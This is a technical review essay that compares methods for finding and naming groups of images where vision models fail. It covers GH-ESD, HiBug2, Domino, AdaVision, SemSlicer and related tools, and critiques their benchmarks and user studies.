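In the first version, the method had a Precision@10 of 0.73 on the detection slices, while the best rival, an adaptation of HiBug to single objects, had 0.31. Precision@10 uses the ten most typical members of each slice, and the table's other columns use five or twenty. The revision adds HiBug2 to the comparison, with tags from either GPT or Gemini. The remaining rival, FACTS, amplifies a classifier's reliance on misleading correlations before it clusters the pictures.

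| Method | Precision@5 | Precision@10 | Precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted from whole images | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted to single objects | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD's original lead of 0.42 shrinks by about three quarters when HiBug2 is included in the comparison. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues took that lead as evidence that locating errors and reasoning about them in the image is important. The newer results suggest that most of the lead was due to poor tags in the adapted HiBug. Its 26 attributes came from conversations with ChatGPT, and although three of them described how much of an object is visible, it scored only 0.19 on errors caused by an object's own appearance, a category that includes partial views. FACTS,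 which works on whole images, did almost as well overall as HiBug did with single objects, so working at the level of objects was not enough by itself.

GH-ESD's remaining lead is probably real but modest. Its scores on the 21 slices range from 0.2 to 1.0, so its average could easily differ by 0.10 with a different choice of slices. But Precision@10 favours methods that return many slices, and HiBug2 returned 36 times as many as GH-ESD. That advantage should shrink as more members of each slice are counted, and GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2 with Gemini does grow, from almost nothing at five members to 0.14 at twenty.

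The improvement was larger for false positives (0.64 against 0.51) than for missed objects (0.79 against 0.72). This is a little surprising, since the main argument for sentences is that they can express relations such as occlusion, which mostly causes misses. HiBug2's tags already did fairly well on missed objects.

Most of GH-ESD's success comes from the language model's general knowledge. The hypotheses that Gemini generated without the data scored 0.62 on their own, about the same as HiBug2. Those generated from image descriptions scored only 0.21, but adding them raised the combined score to 0.73. Some increase was likely because a larger set gives each known slice more chances of a good match. However, the two sets shared only 14% of their patterns, so the image descriptions evidently added some failures that the first set lacked.

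GH-ESD's score on each of the 21 detection slices is exactly the same in both versions, even though every slice grew in the revision. Their combined size rose from 7,179 to 12,752, and the slice of missed blurry faces grew from 825 to 2,265. New cases should have changed at least a few of the scores, so the match is hard to explain. Perhaps only the way of counting changed.

### What the matching sentences describe

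Precision@10 compares the members of two slices, not their descriptions. For each known slice, Zhang and colleagues list the hypothesis whose members matched it best. Some of these pairs are less similar than one would expect from their scores.

| Known slice | Errors | Best-matching hypothesis | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cars that are partly hidden | 1,558 | Cars more than 30% obscured | 0.8 |
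| Missed bicycles seen from the front or back, with someone riding or pushing them | 335 | Bicycle partially occluded by a person | 0.8 |
| Missed people in cars | 249 | Out-of-focus person | 0.9 |
| Dumpsters detected as trucks | 604 | Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 1.0 |
| Cars with open doors detected as trucks | 127 | Freight cars that look like a truck | 0.4 |
| Stroller trolleys detected as bicycles | 33 | Folding bicycle | 0.2 |

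"Out-of-focus person" scores 0.9 for people in cars, although it mentions neither the car nor the window. This may be because people behind a windscreen often look blurred. It may also be because other errors were erased from GESD's detection data. People in cars are the only missed people left, so a hypothesis that picks out missed people for any reason gets full credit. The same thing may have happened in segmentation. The only slice about airplanes covers those whose outlines came out too large when something hid part of the plane. Its best match was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", also at 0.9.

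The bicycle slice, the main example in both versions of the paper, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of occlusion. The experts defined the slice by viewing direction and the presence of a person. A bicycle seen from the front is very narrow, and the rider covers much of what is left. A detector could miss it because of the narrow shape, the rider, or both. "Bicycle partially occluded by a person" fits most of these pictures, but it also fits a bicycle seen from the side with the rider's leg across the frame, which a detector may find easily. Comparing bicycles with and without a rider, all seen from the front, would separate the two explanations.

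Sentences such as "dumpsters that look like a truck" have a different weakness, because they come close to restating the error. For five of the nine false-positive slices, the best hypothesis says that one thing looks like or resembles another. If Qwen gives its highest scores to the dumpsters that look most like trucks, we would expect a detector to mistake these for trucks most often. The useful information is the word "dumpster", which a tag could supply just as well. The adapted HiBug had both "dumpster" and "trailer" on its list of vehicle types.

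### 102 sentences or 3,666 combinations of tags

To compare the descriptions themselves, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini to check whether each discovered slice's description meant the same as a known slice's. Precision here is the share of discovered slices that match a known one, and recall is the share of known slices that match at least one discovered one.

| Descriptions | Number | Precision | Recall |
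|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from GH-ESD | 102 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Tag combinations from HiBug2 | 3,666 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Tag combinations from the adapted HiBug (first version only) | 38,639 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The difference matters to anyone who has to read the list. The recall figures mean that GH-ESD finds about 19 of the 21 known slices and HiBug2 finds about 15. GH-ESD's list has about 75 sentences that match a known slice, or four for each slice it finds, and 27 that match none. HiBug2's list has about 1,300 matching combinations, or nearly 90 for each slice it finds, and more than 2,300 that match none. Even if an engineer could recognise the matching combinations at a glance, she would see the same failure dozens of times in HiBug2's list.

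Three quarters of HiBug2's slices combine three tags. Since a third tag often adds an irrelevant detail, the comparison might have been closer if Zhang and colleagues had scored the 183 single tags and 713 pairs separately. That would have lost some specific slices but made the list much shorter. They argue correctly that tags would still fail on relations, such as a bicycle behind a person, but the known slice for cars covers all partly hidden cars, so it requires no such detail.

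Gemini's role as judge is another reason for caution, because it also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and may more readily match its own phrasing to the experts' sentences than a string of tags. Zhang and colleagues applied a looser criterion to the tags, which should partly offset this. The judge's instructions also contain one of the answers. They pair "non-upright face" with "faces with extreme head tilt" as an example of two descriptions with the same meaning. The first is nearly the name of one of GESD's known slices, and the second is GH-ESD's best hypothesis for it. One slice changes recall by only 0.05, but a fair test would have used an example from outside the benchmark.

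A more general concern is that the same researchers created the method and the benchmark. The experts described failures in short phrases about objects and their condition, and GH-ESD searches for phrases of this kind. "Closed umbrella" and "Vase with no flower or plants inside" appear almost word for word in both lists. The failures are real, since they come from actual detectors. But a failure that is hard to put into words, such as one involving a particular texture or camera artefact, was unlikely to be included in GESD, even though methods that cluster embeddings might have found it.

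On older benchmarks, where the known slices are broad, written hypotheses give little or no advantage. GH-ESD and ViG-FACTS, a version of FACTS that adds text descriptions, both have a perfect Precision@10 on Waterbirds and on blond hair in CelebA. On NICO++, with three strengths of planted correlation, GH-ESD scored 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69, and ViG-FACTS scored 0.60, 0.67 and 0.65.

### Judging the face or the whole photograph

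Zhang and colleagues also measured how much it helps to judge single objects. They kept the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects" and the two models fixed, and changed only whether Qwen judged a particular face or the whole image. Judging faces gave a Precision@10 of 0.80 and a slope statistic T of 1.32, compared with 0.60 and 0.84 for whole images.

This direction is expected, because correct detections elsewhere in a photograph no longer dilute the failure. When each face has its own score, uncovered faces score low and hidden ones score high, so errors rise more steeply with the score.

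The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is only eight correct matches in ten against six. The slopes are probably better evidence because they draw on more faces, but they too come from a single hypothesis. Judging faces one at a time might make little difference for "face at night", since every face in the photograph shares that condition. The experiment also doesn't test whether a sentence is better than a tag, and HiBug2 could mark a single face as partly hidden with a tag.

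### Retraining the bicycle detector

Finally, Zhang and colleagues used the bicycle hypothesis to improve a detector, Faster R-CNN. They scored the 7,113 bicycles in 3,252 COCO training images for "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and flagged every image with a bicycle that scored 0.9 or higher. They then continued training with GroupDRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues had used on Waterbirds, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Each group contained the objects of one class in either the flagged or the unflagged images. For comparison, they trained the same detector further on all the bicycle images without groups.

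| Further training | Mean average precision for bicycles | Mean average recall for bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| All bicycle images | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| GroupDRO with flagged images | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The detector clearly improved, and the results varied little over three repetitions, but it is less clear that the slice was responsible. The GroupDRO run used a learning rate five times as high as the comparison run, so each training step changed the detector more. The GroupDRO run also gave every group the same weight from the start, which makes rare object classes count as much as common ones. A run with GroupDRO, the higher learning rate and randomly flagged images would have shown how much of the gain came from these changes.

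GroupDRO's extra weighting of difficult groups can hardly have had any effect. After each step, GroupDRO multiplies a group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the group's loss and η is 0.00001. With 16 images per step, ten passes through the data take about 2,030 steps. If one group's loss stayed 1 higher than another's throughout, its weight would end up only about 2% higher.

The retraining was also coarser than the hypothesis. The flag applies to the whole image, so a clearly visible bicycle next to a partly hidden one joins the same group. The published gains are for all bicycles, so they don't show whether the detector now misses fewer of those behind people. To show that the narrow hypothesis helped more than a broad one, such as "bicycle and person in the same image", Zhang and colleagues would need to repeat the training with the broad one and compare the two detectors on bicycles that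 a person partly hides.

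## What people can read from a slice: names, hypotheses and misleading labels

Unless a method starts from a written description, as GH-ESD does, a person or another program has to name the groups it returns. The naming can fail even when the method succeeds in finding a group. The name matters because engineers rarely act on the pictures themselves. They use the name to order new photographs, warn a customer or look for a cause.

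### A name that covers more than the slice

Suppose a method returns 20 of the cars in the motorcycle example. All 20 are partly behind a motorcycle, and the detector misses 15 of them. One reader calls the slice "motorcycle in the image" and another calls it "motorcycle hides part of the car". Both names fit all 20 cars. But 100 cars in the dataset fit the first name, and the detector misses 20% of them. Only 25 fit the second, and it misses 60%.

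The first reader has made an easily overlooked error, because the model fails on the slice but not on all the pictures that fit the slice's name. To check a name, one has to measure the model on all the pictures the name covers. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) counts a written hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on all pictures that fit it is more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on all pictures of the object. The detector finds 90% of all cars, so "motorcycle hides part of the car" passes because accuracy on those pictures is 50 points lower, while "motorcycle in the image" fails because accuracy is only 10 points lower.

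### Fifteen students and sixty slices

Johnson and colleagues tested how often people write correct hypotheses. They trained a small network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and planted no failures, so all its errors were natural. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they added four groups of randomly chosen misses to imitate an engineer looking through unsorted errors.

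The participants were 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. They saw each slice as its 20 most typical pictures, with the misses marked in red. For each slice, they had to describe one group on which the network does badly, select the pictures that fit the description, and rate how hard the slice was to describe.

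This gave 180 descriptions. To check them, the researchers used CLIP to find the 80 pictures most similar to each description, looked through them and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the network's accuracy on these pictures with its accuracy on the 100 pictures closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching pictures. Narrow descriptions match fewer pictures, so the results are probably more informative about broad descriptions than narrow ones.

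| Pictures shown | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over the baseline of random misses could be due to chance. The percentages depend on how the researchers sampled the pictures. With two other sampling methods, Domino's share was 53% and 89%, and the baseline's was 20% and 48%, but the order of the three stayed the same.

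The students found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random misses, but a description that fitted most of the pictures was no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues think this is because a search for high error may select only the failures from a larger group, the problem Plumb and colleagues illustrated with zebras.

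Readers also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, all three descriptions differed from each other. Some of the disagreement may be about how broad the group is. Under the instructions for judging equivalence, for example, "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" count as different, because the second also covers children who aren't eating.

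The task may have made some slices harder to name. In a pilot study, students could write freely and often joined two groups with "or", for example describing a slice as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes beside a striped animal. The main study allowed only one group per slice. If a slice merges two failure modes, a description with "or" may be the accurate one.

The check is also less reliable for occlusion. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the pictures that CLIP placed closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher. If so, a search for partly hidden broccoli would tend to return the mildest cases, and a correct hypothesis about occlusion could fail the check.

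This test covered two early methods on one small network, with students rather than people who knew the application. Later user studies of slice discovery have been less demanding. Chen and colleagues had four practitioners compare HiBug2 with the older HiBug on a bear classifier, and all four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, including coherence and usefulness for debugging. But the comparison measured preference, and people can prefer slices that mislead them.

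### Where automatic names come from

Domino can name its slices automatically. One version uses a language model to fill in sentence templates and CLIP to match the results to the slice. Another uses a captioning model. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues tested both on six ImageNet classes in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022). About 60% of the template names and a third of the caption names were nonsensical or left out the object in question (for example, "a photo of setup by banana").

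Sensible names could also mislead. One caption described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that fitted this description. Even a caption this specific can cover many pictures that the model handles well, because its details may have nothing to do with the errors.

Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) presented in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, uses single words or short phrases instead of sentences. A captioning model describes every misclassified picture of a class, and a second program extracts the common keywords. Each keyword a then gets a score:

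score(a) = average similarity of a to the misclassified pictures − average similarity of a to the correctly classified pictures

The scores compare similarity in CLIP's embedding space. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "bird" and "species" scored close to zero because they fit the pictures the model classified correctly and those it got wrong equally well.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between this score and the classifier's accuracy on pictures that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their accuracy measure also compares the CLIP similarities of right and wrong pictures. The two numbers would largely agree even if CLIP misunderstood the keyword. Bias-to-Text also provides a more independent figure, which *Clarify* (2024) describes as the accuracy on pictures whose captions contain the keyword. *Clarify*'s researchers still ran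 into problems when they tried the automatic keywords on several ImageNet classes with known spurious correlations.

The keywords come from captions, so they can be more specific than names from a fixed list. Kim and colleagues point out that "bamboo" is more specific than "land", the name of the background in Waterbirds. But a single word rarely expresses a relation. In the motorcycle example, 20% of the missed cars and 9% of the detected ones are in scenes with a motorcycle, so the keyword "motorcycle" would probably get a positive score. The reader would then see only this broad name, even if the captions said that the motorcycle was in front of the car.

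In medicine, text often comes with the images. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to chest X-rays with their written reports and technical data, such as the direction of the view. They name a slice by the words that distinguish it from correctly classified X-rays of the same class:

distinctiveness of a word = its average weight in the error slice − its average weight in the correct cases

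A word has a high weight if it is frequent in one report but rare in the others. The researchers planted three kinds of failure. When the failure involved medical devices, the distinctive words included "tube" and "line". For side views, the top word was "lateral". For wrong labels on frontal views, the word was "portable", because portable machines take frontal X-rays.

Text also helped find some of the slices. For side views, Precision@10 was 0.62 with images alone, 0.74 with reports alone and 0.91 with technical data alone. The last result is unsurprising, since the technical data include the view. For the wrong labels, Precision@10 was only 0.36 with technical data alone, and more than half the runs returned no valid slice.

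Several of these automatic names need interpretation:

| Automatic name | What the pictures had in common |
|---|---|
| Bamboo | Waterbirds on land |
| Cave | Wardrobes in dark places, often in low-income countries |
| Window | Artificial frost over the whole picture |
| Portable | Chest X-rays from the front |

Someone who knows radiology will connect "portable" with frontal views, but other readers may think the portable machine causes the errors. The word also covers only part of the planted failure, because hospitals take many frontal X-rays with fixed machines.

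### Collecting everything that fits the name

One remedy is to keep the name and replace the slice with all the examples that fit it. SemSlicer, from *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, uses a language model to check every example in a dataset against a criterion such as "related to Muslims". The resulting group includes cases that the model under test gets right, so its error rate covers all the examples matched to the name, not just the failures. Zhang and colleagues' GH-ESD applies the same principle to objects in images by scoring both correct and wrong detections.

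The tests of SemSlicer used only text, such as online comments and product reviews. Its researchers compared its groups with 26 known ones:

| Instructions to the language model | Average F1 score | Cost per criterion for 6,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 63.0% | $0.26 |
| Standard question and eight examples labelled by a stronger model | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| Question edited by a person, and eight such examples | 75.9% | $9.56 |

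The researchers estimate that paying people to label the same comments would cost $432. Accuracy was much lower for some rare criteria. For example, only 2.5% of the comments were about men, and the best automatic setup had an F1 score of just 30% for them. However, when the researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake, they judged that 24 did fit the criterion.

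The groups were accurate enough for their main purpose, finding where models do poorly. The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 known groups. The best automatic setup identified all seven, with one false alarm.

SemSlicer also lets the user change how specific the criterion is. In a small case study, one researcher asked for texts about "gender" and got many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalance between genders, and producing new groups for this narrower criterion took seven minutes. The first criterion had been clear enough, but the researcher found out it was too broad only after seeing the results.

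### Changing the group or the name

*VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee) lets people build groups of pictures by hand to look for bias, rather than wrong answers, in models such as CLIP. The user enters two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". VLSlice calculates how much each picture's rank changes from the first caption to the second, then clusters pictures that look alike and have similar changes in rank. The user combines clusters into a group and names it. She can then ask for more clusters like it, or for counterfactual clusters, which look similar but change rank in the opposite direction.

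In a study with 22 people, some used VLSlice and the others used a plain sorted list. Each person did two tasks of 15 minutes each. VLSlice users collected about 85 more pictures per task, and their groups were more coherent, measured by how well other people could spot pictures that didn't belong. They didn't find significantly more groups, and they rated VLSlice as slightly harder to learn.

Many people using the sorted list named a group "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. A VLSlice user built much the same group, but he saw from the counterfactual clusters that it covered only part of formal wear. He decided his group was really "men in suits" and began a second one for women's formal clothes. He could also have kept the name and added the women to the first group. Either choice makes the name fit the group, but the first produces two finer slices and the second produces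 one coarser slice.

Changing only the name is riskier if the new name is broader. In VISLIX, for example, Yan and colleagues let a user shorten "red bus" to "bus". The shorter name is better if the detector also mistakes buses of other colours for cars, but a user can't tell this from the red buses alone.

### Searching for new failures by description

AdaVision, a tool Gao and colleagues introduced in the same paper, starts with a broad description and narrows it as the user finds failures. The user types a phrase such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The model under test labels them, and the user marks some of the results as correct, wrong or off topic. The next search combines the phrase with the embeddings of up to three earlier pictures, preferably failures. The user can rename the group at any time, and a language model suggests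 other descriptions to try.

Forty people with training in machine learning used AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain CLIP search, and rated the work as easier (3.05 versus 4.10 on a five-point difficulty scale). Twelve of them found at least two distinct weaknesses with AdaVision, compared with only one using the plain search. Some found occlusion failures in a commercial detector, which missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

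Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's descriptions with Domino's automatic names, leaving out the nonsensical ones. For each description, they counted how often two classifiers failed on 50 new pictures that matched it.

| Source of the description | Failures of the stronger classifier | Failures of the weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
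| Domino with captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

"Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models", which introduced AdaVision, concludes that Domino's names are hardly better than no name, partly because the stronger classifier failed on 11.5% of the original ImageNet pictures. But that figure uses a different definition of failure. The stronger classifier failed five or six times as often on pictures matching Domino's names as on new pictures of the same objects in general. AdaVision's lead over Domino is still large, but it had an advantage because its users searched the same collection that later supplied the test pictures, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation set.

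AdaVision relies on CLIP to search for images, and CLIP works less well when a description contains several relations. "A motorcycle in front of a car" and "a car in front of a motorcycle" use the same words, so CLIP may return similar pictures for both. The user can still guide the search towards cars hidden behind motorcycles by marking failures, but the written name may be less specific than the group she has found.

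### Broad and narrow names in use

A few broad slices with plain names are usually best for reporting a weakness to others. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that delays the launch of a self-driving car in snowy areas because its detector misses stop signs there. The name "snow" is useful because people can tell where it snows and plan around it, which they can't do for the moments when a motorcycle will cover part of a car. Few readers would work through HiBug2's thousands of combinations, and CB-SLICE's mistaken concepts make sense only to people who know the model.

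When a name covers more examples than the slice contains, the reported miss rate should include all of them. The slice of 20 cars has a miss rate of 75%, but a report on "scenes with a motorcycle" should give 20%, the rate for all the cars in such scenes. The name must also be clear enough for someone else to apply. "Far away from the camera" doesn't specify a distance, so two people could check it on different pictures and reach different conclusions.

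An engineer collecting data needs a narrow group of images more than a narrow description of them. She can search with a broad description, run the model on the results and keep the failures. In the motorcycle example, only a quarter of the cars in scenes with a motorcycle are partly hidden by one, but three quarters of the cars the model misses in those scenes are. She could therefore collect mostly partly hidden cars even if the search engine can't find images by whether one object hides another. She would still need someone to draw the correct boxes, because AdaVision records only whether the model was right.

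Gao and colleagues tested this approach on the stronger ImageNet classifier by training it further on 600 pictures found with AdaVision, 20 for each of 30 descriptions. Its accuracy on new pictures that fitted these descriptions rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same objects raised accuracy on the new pictures to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement required no knowledge of the failures.

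To find the cause of an error, people need narrow slices, preferably in pairs that differ in one respect. AdaVision users found that the classifier often predicts "microwave" for pictures of kitchen countertops, whether or not they contain one. The slice "bananas" would have been too broad to reveal this, and "bananas on a kitchen countertop" must be compared with bananas elsewhere to show that the countertop matters.

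Disagreement among readers can help, because each reading of a slice is a hypothesis to test. If one engineer blames the motorcycle and another blames the hidden door, they can look at cars with a motorcycle beside them and at cars whose doors are hidden by a bus. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should look for counterexamples to a user's hypothesis, whereas most existing tools retrieve more pictures like the ones that prompted it.
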